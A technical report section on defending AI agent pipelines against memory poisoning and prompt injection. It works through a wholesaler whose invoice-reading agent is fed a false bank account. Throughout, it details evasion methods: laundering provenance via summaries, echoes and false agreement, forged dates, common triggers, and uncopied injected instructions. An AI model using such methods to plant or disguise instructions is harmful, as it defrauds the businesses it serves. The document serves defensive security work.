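| Window | Trigger about every 10 days | Trigger about once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 days | 63% | 2.7% |
| 30 days | 95% | 7.9% |
| 90 days | 99.99% | 22% |

Expiry dates are therefore most useful against entries triggered by a rare event, such as an annual audit. They do almost nothing against an entry like the one in the Gemini attack, whose trigger would probably occur within a day. An attacker who knows the window can choose a common trigger.

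Deleting the entry also does not undo its earlier effects. If the payments agent copies the false number into the accounting system on day 10, the number will still be there when the memory entry expires.

### What OWASP's guidelines ask for

Entry ASI06 of OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, published in December 2025, covers memory and context poisoning (OWASP, 2025). Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes the entry's nine guidelines and compares them with Biotrackr, a health-data agent he built as a side project.

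One of the guidelines is to expire unverified memory "to limit poison persistence". Another recommends trust scores for entries in shared stores, with unverified entries decaying or expiring over time. A third requires two factors before the system brings up high-impact memory, such as a score for provenance (the record of where an entry came from) and a tag showing that a person has verified the entry. The guidelines also call for source attribution in general. The quoted wording does not specify how many days an entry should last or how fast its score should fall.

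OWASP's guideline applies expiry only to unverified memory, which avoids discarding facts that somebody has checked. Its stated aim is only to limit how long poisoned memory persists. The 30-day rule in the example did this, but the first payment can still be lost under such a rule.

Decay is a gradual form of expiry. Velida's sample code multiplies a message's trust score by a factor that falls with age:

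trust now = original trust × exp(−0.01 × age in days)

The code leaves out unverified messages whose score is below 0.5. Every message starts at 1.0 by default, so a planted message still has a score of 0.90 on day 10 and is included. It drops out after 69 days. To exclude it by day 10, the operator would have to raise the decay rate from 0.01 to about 0.07, and correct but unverified messages would drop out just as quickly. A lower starting score also shortens the time. At the original rate, a message that started at 0.6 because it came from an outside document would drop out after 18 days.

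For high-impact memory, Velida suggests a stricter rule. The score must be at least 0.7, and the message must be either verified by a person or less than 24 hours old. This rule would reject the unverified entry on day 10 but accept it on the day it was planted, because the code accepts a recent date in place of verification. OWASP's example calls for provenance and human verification, and a message's age establishes neither.

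Velida recommends this code but has not built it into Biotrackr. The agent's cached tool results expire after five minutes to an hour, while its stored conversations never expire. He calls this the biggest gap and suggests a 90-day limit.

An operator can also delete memory when a task ends instead of waiting for it to expire. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends purging, encrypting or disabling stored memory that is no longer needed, partly to prevent reuse of tool outputs from earlier sessions. If somebody discovers a poisoned entry before it expires, the operator needs a way to restore a clean version. OWASP's guidelines recommend snapshots for this, and Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool that includes them.

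### Summaries that restart the clock

An expiry date works only if the entry keeps its original date. Suppose the wholesaler's program summarizes the month's memory entries on 25 June and gives the summary that date. The original entry with the false account number expires on 2 July, but the summary repeats the number and remains valid until 25 July. If the program writes a new summary from the old one on 20 July, the number remains valid until 19 August. As long as the program rewrites the text at least once every 30 days, the number never expires, even though no entry is ever older than the limit.

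Such rewriting is common. Mem0, a memory framework that Louck used in one of his tests, uses a language model to extract facts from incoming text, and it rewrites stored content when it consolidates entries. Velida points out that conversation history has a similar effect, because continuing an old conversation puts the agent's earlier answers back into its context. If the agent repeats an old error, the new message has a current date. OWASP's guidelines advise against automatically feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory, but an agent that works on long tasks often depends on its own summaries.

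The remedy is for a derived entry to inherit the date of its oldest source. For an entry y made from sources x₁ to xₙ, the rule is

date(y) = min( date(x₁), date(x₂), …, date(xₙ) )

Under this rule, every summary of the false invoice keeps the date 1 June. If the sources have windows of different lengths, such as a bank balance that may be valid for an hour and a contract that may be valid for a year, the program should instead give the summary the earliest expiry date among them. Ordinary code, not the model, has to set this date, using a record of everything the model had in its context when it wrote the entry.

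The rule should also apply to the first write. In Microsoft's scenario, the assistant reads the document days before it stores anything. If that gap is ten days and a 30-day limit is counted from the memory write, the attacker's text can still affect the assistant up to 40 days after it read the document.

Inherited dates can make useful memory disappear very quickly. Suppose a summary draws on n entries, and their ages are independent and spread evenly between zero and W. The oldest entry will on average have an age of nW/(n + 1), so the summary has an average of

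W / (n + 1)

left before it expires. With a 30-day window, a summary of three entries lasts 7.5 days on average, and a summary of ten lasts 2.7 days. A report on 300 suppliers would last about 2.4 hours, even if 299 of the entries were fresh and only one was about to expire.

The wholesaler can reduce this loss by storing each supplier's details as a separate entry and building the report from the current entries whenever somebody needs it. It can also renew an entry by looking up the fact again. But if the program renews supplier 117's account number from the portal the attacker controls, it gives the false number a new date. The program should renew such facts only from a source the supplier cannot edit, such as the list of accounts an employee has verified by telephone.

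Documents in a retrieval collection pose the same problem. When the program removes an expired document, the memory entries based on it remain, but the program can find them through the source labels described earlier.

### Why the newest text may be the attacker's

If an employee verified an account number in January and an attacker uploaded an invoice with a false one this morning, an expiry rule can remove the correct number and keep the false one. Ranking by date can also favor the false number long before the correct one expires.

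Suppose a search program ranks documents by multiplying how well each one matches the question by Velida's decay factor. The verified record is 200 days old and has a match of 0.90. The attacker's page is new and has a match of only 0.80. Their scores are

verified record: 0.90 × exp(−0.01 × 200) = 0.12

attacker's page: 0.80 × exp(−0.01 × 0) = 0.80

The attacker's page scores far higher than the verified record. At this decay rate, the verified record would lose its lead after only 12 days. Preferring recent text may still be sensible for news or stock levels, because the older document is more likely to be wrong. But a supplier's bank account rarely changes, and an unexpected new number is itself suspicious.

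A document's date may also be false. Whoever writes a web page or an invoice chooses the date shown on it, and the sender of a file can usually change the date in its metadata. An attacker will choose a recent date to pass an age limit, or may choose an old one to make a page look established.

The operator can avoid forged dates by recording when its own code fetched the document. But the fetch date does not show when the text was written, so a five-year-old page fetched today looks new. The operator could also record when it first saw a particular text, using a hash to recognise it. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an attacker could easily make old text look new.

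A waiting period would reverse the preference for recent text. The payment tool could reject any account number that the wholesaler first saw less than three days ago, unless an employee has confirmed it. This would give the real supplier time to object, but it would also delay payments after genuine account changes, and it would not deter an attacker who can wait ten days.

Microsoft's design principles call for checking an entry's relevance and signs of tampering, as well as its freshness, each time an agent retrieves it. They also require clear information about an entry's origin before the system stores it. Microsoft describes these principles as the direction it is developing toward and gives no measurements of how well they work.

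### Authority that follows origin

Louck argues that whether a memory entry can support an action should depend on where the entry came from. In his design, a program outside the model labels every entry when the agent stores it. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes may inform an answer but not support an action. An entry from an untrusted outside source cannot support an action by itself, regardless of its age.

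An attacker can try to hide the origin, which Louck calls laundering. He considers three ways, which in the purchasing pipeline would look like this:

- **Summary:** the reader agent rewrites the invoice, and the result looks like the agent's own note.
- **Echo:** the agent passes the false account number to a trusted accounting tool, which returns it in its answer.
- **False agreement:** the attacker uploads several documents with the same account number, so that they seem to confirm each other.

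Louck's program counters the first two by giving derived text the lowest trust level of any of its inputs, much as an inherited date comes from the oldest source. It counters the third by counting only confirmations from independent trusted sources. If an account number comes from an invoice, the payment goes ahead only when two of these sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the number, or when the user authorises that exact payment.

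The authorisation covers the tool, the account and the amount. It also contains a timestamp and a nonce and works only once, so Louck's design still uses freshness for approvals.

Louck tested the design on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek Chat. He compared five conditions, one of which was no defence at all. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action:

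| Condition | Planted entry used directly | Entry laundered first |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Record of which entry came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Access control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority had no failures in 192 runs of the direct attack or in 192 runs of each kind of laundering. These results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%. It also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When Louck removed the origin labels in a separate test, the attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence.

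Louck then ran the design with Mem0. The attack succeeded in 50% of runs without the defence and in none of the 96 runs with it. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because Louck's program stored them in a separate record. An operator could keep inherited dates in the same record, where summarising cannot reset them.

### What the zero depends on

The main assumption is that every label is correct when the agent stores the entry. Louck assumes that the program can identify the channel through which text arrives and that an attacker cannot forge this identity. If an attacker controls a supposedly trusted tool, the tool's false answers get a trusted label. Requiring two independent confirmations limits the damage, but in a test where the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of the attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations reduced the success rate to zero.

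The prompts that Microsoft found would be a difficult case. Clicking the button puts the text in the user's own input field, so a program that labels text by channel could record the company's words as the user's. Even with a correct label, Louck's design might not prevent biased recommendations, because it blocks actions but lets untrusted memory influence answers as long as the system shows where the text came from.

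The comparison with other defences is also less informative than it looks in the table. Louck's version of single-session access control treats all stored memory as clean, so it performs the same as no defence. A version that saved its labels with each memory entry might do better. The trust score in the test rates only content, and none of the conditions uses an expiry date or a score that decays with age, so the results don't show how many attacks an age limit would have stopped.

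Some of the attacks included false claims of confirmation designed to defeat Louck's method. None succeeded against it, but they were a weaker test than they might appear, because they succeeded in only 22% of runs against undefended agents, compared with 44% for the plainest attacks.

Louck also used a model checker, a program that examines every possible state of a simplified system, and found no violation in 3,270 states. That system had three memory slots and at most two sessions. His extension of the result to larger systems relies partly on an argument made by hand. In a real agent, it may also be hard to tell which stored value the model used for an action. One of Louck's supporting studies identified the value by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

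If two trusted sources are not available, the user must confirm the action. Louck does not know how often this would happen. With several hundred suppliers, the wholesaler could face the fatigue from repeated approval requests mentioned earlier.

Origin labels also do not detect genuine information that has become outdated, such as the number of an account the supplier has closed. The wholesaler therefore needs to store both an origin and a date with each account number, because a number from an invoice needs confirmation even on the day it arrives, and a confirmed number must be looked up again when its freshness window ends.

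## What the two controls catch together and what an alert is worth

Suppose the wholesaler runs both controls in the purchasing pipeline, using the document canaries described earlier. A gateway refuses approvals older than one day, tool results older than one hour and memory entries older than 30 days. Each summary takes the date of its oldest source. The pipeline has no other safeguards.

### Seven cases

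No published study appears to test canaries and freshness windows together, so the following table is reasoning from the separate evidence on each control.

| Case | Canary search | Freshness window |
|---|---|---|
| The reader agent copies an injected instruction into memory | Logs the match, but raises an alert only if the canary later reaches a forbidden place | Accepts it |
| An agent obeys an instruction without copying it | Finds nothing unusual | Accepts it |
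| An agent paraphrases a false account number | Finds nothing if the canary is gone | Accepts it for 30 days |
| A recent tool result arrives in another task | Finds nothing, because the code marks only documents | Accepts it |
| An approval from March arrives in June | Finds nothing | **Refuses it** |
| An attacker planted a memory entry five weeks ago | May identify the source | **Refuses it** |
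| An attacker planted a web page this morning | Raises an alert only if the canary reaches a forbidden place | Accepts it |

The freshness window stops the expired approval and the five-week-old memory entry, although it would have let the same entry through in its third week. The canary search is not certain to stop anything. An instruction copied into supplier 117's own memory entry only produces a log entry, because the canary is allowed there.

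Both controls miss an instruction that an agent obeys without copying. For example, a hidden line in the invoice could instruct the reader agent not to mention that the bank account is new. The summary would then include the amount, date and account number, but not the remark that would have made an employee suspicious. A simple log may not reveal the instruction's influence either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that such a log may show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

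The paraphrased account number gets through because it is new and has lost its canary, and the misdirected tool result does because it may be only a second old. The wholesaler needs other controls for these cases, such as labels kept outside the text, binding checks and a list of verified bank accounts.

More canaries would not close these gaps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains why in a proposition: if a defence reads only one part of a system and the attack changes only another part, the defence receives the same input with or without the attack, so its chance of detection does not change. This is almost true by definition, but it means in practice that an informed attacker will use whichever part has no control.

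### The nearest thing to a joint test

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines two related controls in one gateway. The gateway compares outgoing tool calls with short stretches of text from earlier sources, which resembles a canary search without planted strings. It also accepts an approval only for the exact parameters that somebody approved, and only for a limited time and number of uses (by default, 30 minutes and three uses).

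The text comparison produced false alarms and could be evaded. In 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, the gateway refused at least one step. In a test with a forged note giving permission to delete a mailbox permanently, the gateway refused a call, but the agent rewrote the parameters and a later call to the simulated deletion tool went through.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two host programs on 12 business tasks. The targeted tool call occurred in all 12 tasks on the host that could only record findings, and in 2 on the host that could block calls. Blocking probably explains part of this difference, but the comparison is unfair because an instruction that carried the scenario's content reached only the recording host. They also counted all refusals by the authorisation checks together, so the effect of expiry is unknown.

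### How many alerts are true

Now take an operator much larger than the wholesaler, with 100,000 agent runs a day, of which attackers reach 10. Suppose the two controls together detect 60% of attacked runs and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. On an average day they give

true alerts: 10 × 0.60 = 6

false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

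About 6% of the alerts are true. If an employee takes ten minutes to check each one, the operator pays for almost 18 hours of work a day to find six attacks.

In general, if π is the share of runs under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack | alert) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be true. Axelsson believed that security staff would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if few of them were true.

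The next table shows which improvements help most in the illustrative example.

| Change | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Alerts only for payments to a new account | 4.8 | 2 | 71% |

The last row assumes that 2,000 of the runs pay an account for the first time and that 8 of the 10 attacks are among them. The operator would miss slightly more attacks, but its staff could investigate every alert. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this kind of restriction to high-value decisions, and adds that more false alarms may be justified when an alert leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it interrupts routine business.

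Tests of detectors show the same effect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a simple statistical detector that examines which tools an agent called and how. Given one attacked and one harmless session, it rated the attacked one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were under attack, only 7.6% of its alerts would be true, and if 0.1% were, only 0.4% would be. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the share of true alerts from a detector of injected text fell from 89% to 7% when injections went from one text in ten to one in a thousand.

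### Where the false alarms come from

Chance matches with 128-bit canaries are rare enough to ignore, so almost all false canary alerts come from an agent copying marked text for a good reason. For instance, the payments agent may quote supplier 117's delivery terms to a haulage company that nobody had added to the list of allowed destinations. If one harmless run in a thousand does something like this, the false-alarm rate is at least 0.1%.

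The value of an alert depends on the kind of harmless work agents do as much as on its volume. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. With attacks in 2% of sessions, 11.7% of alerts would be true if all harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were look-alikes. An operator whose agents quote documents all day should expect many more false canary alerts than one whose agents only fill in forms.

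When the same harmless quotation keeps causing alerts, the operator can add its destination to the allowed list. Hostile text from the same source can then reach that destination too, so the exception should cover one supplier and one recipient, not the whole company.

Freshness refusals usually have ordinary causes as well. A manager may approve an invoice on Friday afternoon for a payment on Monday. By then the approval is too old and the gateway correctly refuses it, but nobody has attacked the pipeline. The operator should count such refusals separately from canary alerts, because combining them would hide the few that deserve investigation.

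### What a quiet day means

In the same example, 99,894 runs cause no alert, and four of them are under attack. A run that causes no alert is therefore 99.996% likely to be harmless. Attacks are so rare that the figure would be 99.99% without any detector. Axelsson made the same point about his network, where the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the detection rate.

A whole day without a true alert seems to be stronger evidence. How strong it is depends on how the misses arise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker is active on a given day and attacks ten runs, and that staff recognise every true alert. After a quiet day, the chance that an attacker was active is as follows:

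| How detection works | Chance that an attacker was active |
|---|---|
| Every attacked run has a separate 60% chance of detection | 0.001% |
| 60% of attackers always leave a marker, and 40% never do | 4.3% |
| 5% of attackers always leave a marker, and 95% never do | 9.5% |

The average detection rate is 60% in both of the first two rows, but a lack of alerts is much weaker evidence that no attack occurred in the second, because the controls miss an undetectable attack even if it is repeated ten times. If the most likely attacks leave no marker, as in the last row, a day without alerts hardly changes the operator's estimate.

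The default canary checks that Gakh and Bahsi tested would have raised no alert on many days when the agent was revealing its system prompt. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that missed an attack on an agent's memory. It looked for an agent that searched its memory and then sent an email. When the surrounding program, rather than the agent, selected the planted entry and put it in the context, the attack still worked, but there was no search for the detector to find.

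A detector can also be silent because it has broken. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents, plants new random canaries for every request and uses a model to test the input. If the test fails with an error, the system records the result as inconclusive, and after three errors in a row it warns the operator.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of the two controls gives their joint miss rate only if the misses are independent. If the canary search misses 40% of attacks and the freshness window misses 50%, then with independent misses, 20% of attacks get past both. But suppose 35% of all attacks use new text that an agent obeys without copying. Both controls miss all of these, so their joint miss rate is at least 35%.

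*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact relation for two controls with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, and multiplying the two miss rates gives the joint miss rate only when ρ = 0. In the example, a joint miss rate of 35% means ρ is about 0.61. ρ can also be negative, if each control tends to catch what the other misses. With miss rates of 40% and 50%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0% to 40%, so testing the two controls separately doesn't determine it.

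*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested controls that judge whether an agent's proposed action is dangerous, and measured how often two of them missed the same action. Two language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text rules missed 13.4% alone. The rules and one model both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

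This suggests that controls of different kinds can complement each other well. But Yang stresses that the results do not establish independence, and the test had no attacker who adapted to the controls. On actions from an unfamiliar area, the rules missed 53%. Canary searches and date checks also differ in kind, but an attacker can evade both by uploading a new invoice that contains nothing an agent needs to copy to a forbidden place.

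### Stopping the action before the tool runs

After a canary alert, the code should first hold the pending action, as it did with the email to supplier 305. If the code searched the log five seconds after the email went out, it would find the same string, but supplier 305 would already have the prices. An attack may need just one step between exposure and harm, so there may be no call before the harmful one to stop. Abbasi and colleagues say their own detector's detection rate counts sessions that an operator identifies afterwards, not actions that the detector prevents.

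Text streamed to a user's screen needs to be checked while the model is still producing it. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* describes code that searches each new piece of output together with the previous one, so it also finds a canary split between the two. The code can then stop the rest of the answer, but the user may already have read the earlier part unless the system delays the display.

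Holding an email for ten minutes does little harm and is easy to undo, so the code can do it after every alert, even if only 6% of alerts are true. Stronger measures should wait until an employee has looked at the alert. If the code blocked all memory from the source of every alert, it would block about 100 harmless sources a day for the operator in the example.

### Quarantining and repairing memory

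If the employee finds a hostile instruction in supplier 117's invoice, the wholesaler should quarantine every memory entry that came from the invoice, which means the program keeps the entries but no longer gives them to any model. The program should select the entries by their source labels, because some may have lost the canary.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises operators to quarantine harmful content and record its lineage before they delete anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence. The record should include anything derived from the content, such as summaries, learned skills and shared files, since any of these may bring it back.

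*memorywire* (2026), a paper on a common format for agent memory, tested seven ways to repair a memory store with 30 planted entries. The score rewarded removing the planted entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the planted text from returning. Methods that deleted nothing or everything scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. No automatic method could remove instructions embedded in otherwise true entries from trusted sources while sparing the rest of the store. *memorywire* relies on quarantine and human review for these entries.

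Deleting harmless memories along with the planted one is a common mistake. In *MemSecBench* (2026), 86.3% of the poisoned cases passed the check that the planted memory was gone, but only 62.5% passed the check that harmless memories had survived. After the deletion, the wholesaler should run the affected tasks again. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the planted entry and repeating the memory search corrected over 90% of the answers that the entry had corrupted. Repeating a task does not undo a payment, so employees must still check what the agent did before the repair.

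### Fetching stale inputs and replacing exposed strings

When the gateway refuses a stale input, the program should fetch it again from the original source and tie the new copy to the current task. Bank details should come from a source that the supplier cannot edit. If an approval has expired, the manager has to see the invoice again, because putting today's date on the March approval would defeat the check. A single refusal needs no investigation, but several copies of the same old approval within an hour may mean that somebody is replaying it or a program is stuck in a loop.

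If a canary has left the company, the operator should treat it as known to an attacker, who could remove it from stolen text or plant it elsewhere. The operator's code should therefore do the following:

1. Issue a new canary for the document or system prompt and use it in every later copy.
2. Keep the old canary in the registry and record when it became known, so that the search still recognises older copies.
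3. Treat later matches with the old canary as weaker evidence, because somebody may have planted it deliberately.

The operator should also replace any passwords or access keys in the same text, since leaking these can do far more damage than leaking the canary. Using a new leak canary for every conversation, as Vigil does, limits the first problem, because knowing the string from one conversation doesn't help anyone remove the string in the next.

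### Testing both controls with planted cases

The wholesaler can measure how well its controls work by planting harmless test cases in a copy of the pipeline. It needs a version of each of the seven cases for every channel where that case could occur, including supplier uploads, web pages, tool results, messages between agents, approvals and existing memory. Each version should run without controls, with the canary search alone, with the freshness checks alone and with both. Only the runs with both controls measure the joint miss rate directly.

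*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that the components of 16 out of 19 layered defences had been tested by removing or isolating them. Such a test shows what a component contributes in its present form, but not what a better version would add. In the defence the paper examined, replacing one stage with a much stronger classifier barely changed the overall result. The wholesaler should therefore also test an improvement, such as a canary in every paragraph, before paying for it.

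For each channel, the wholesaler should report these counts:

| What to count | Why |
|---|---|
| Test cases that reached an agent | An attack that never arrived says nothing about the controls |
| Planted entries written to memory, still active after a waiting period, and later placed in a prompt | Storage, survival and use are separate steps |
| Canaries that survived each rewriting | Shows where the search loses track |
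| Alerts before the tool ran, and alerts after it | Only the earlier ones could prevent harm |
| Wrong actions that the agent chose, and wrong actions that took effect | Separates the model's behaviour from the gateway's |
| Harmless runs with an alert or a refusal, by type of task | Gives the false-alarm rate |
| Blocked cases in which the legitimate task then succeeded | Shows whether work can continue |
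| Runs that ended in an error | Stops a failed run from counting as a success |

The three memory counts follow *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which measures them separately. The count of completed tasks follows Zhi and colleagues' recovery rate. They left out runs in which the recovery failed, but the wholesaler should include them.

The operator should fix the length of each window and the threshold of any statistical detector before the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* chose its thresholds on the same harmless texts it used for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

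The number of runs limits what a test can show. If 60 of 100 different attacks cause an alert, the true detection rate may be anywhere from about 50% to 69%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. These runs should come from the pipeline's normal work, because simple tasks would contain too few of the quotations that set off a canary search.

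Planted cases are also useful in daily operation. The wholesaler could upload one test invoice every morning and make an agent copy its canary to a forbidden test address. If no alert arrives, the search has stopped working and needs repair. The invoice should come from an invented supplier that the payment tool always refuses to pay, so that a failed test cannot send out money.
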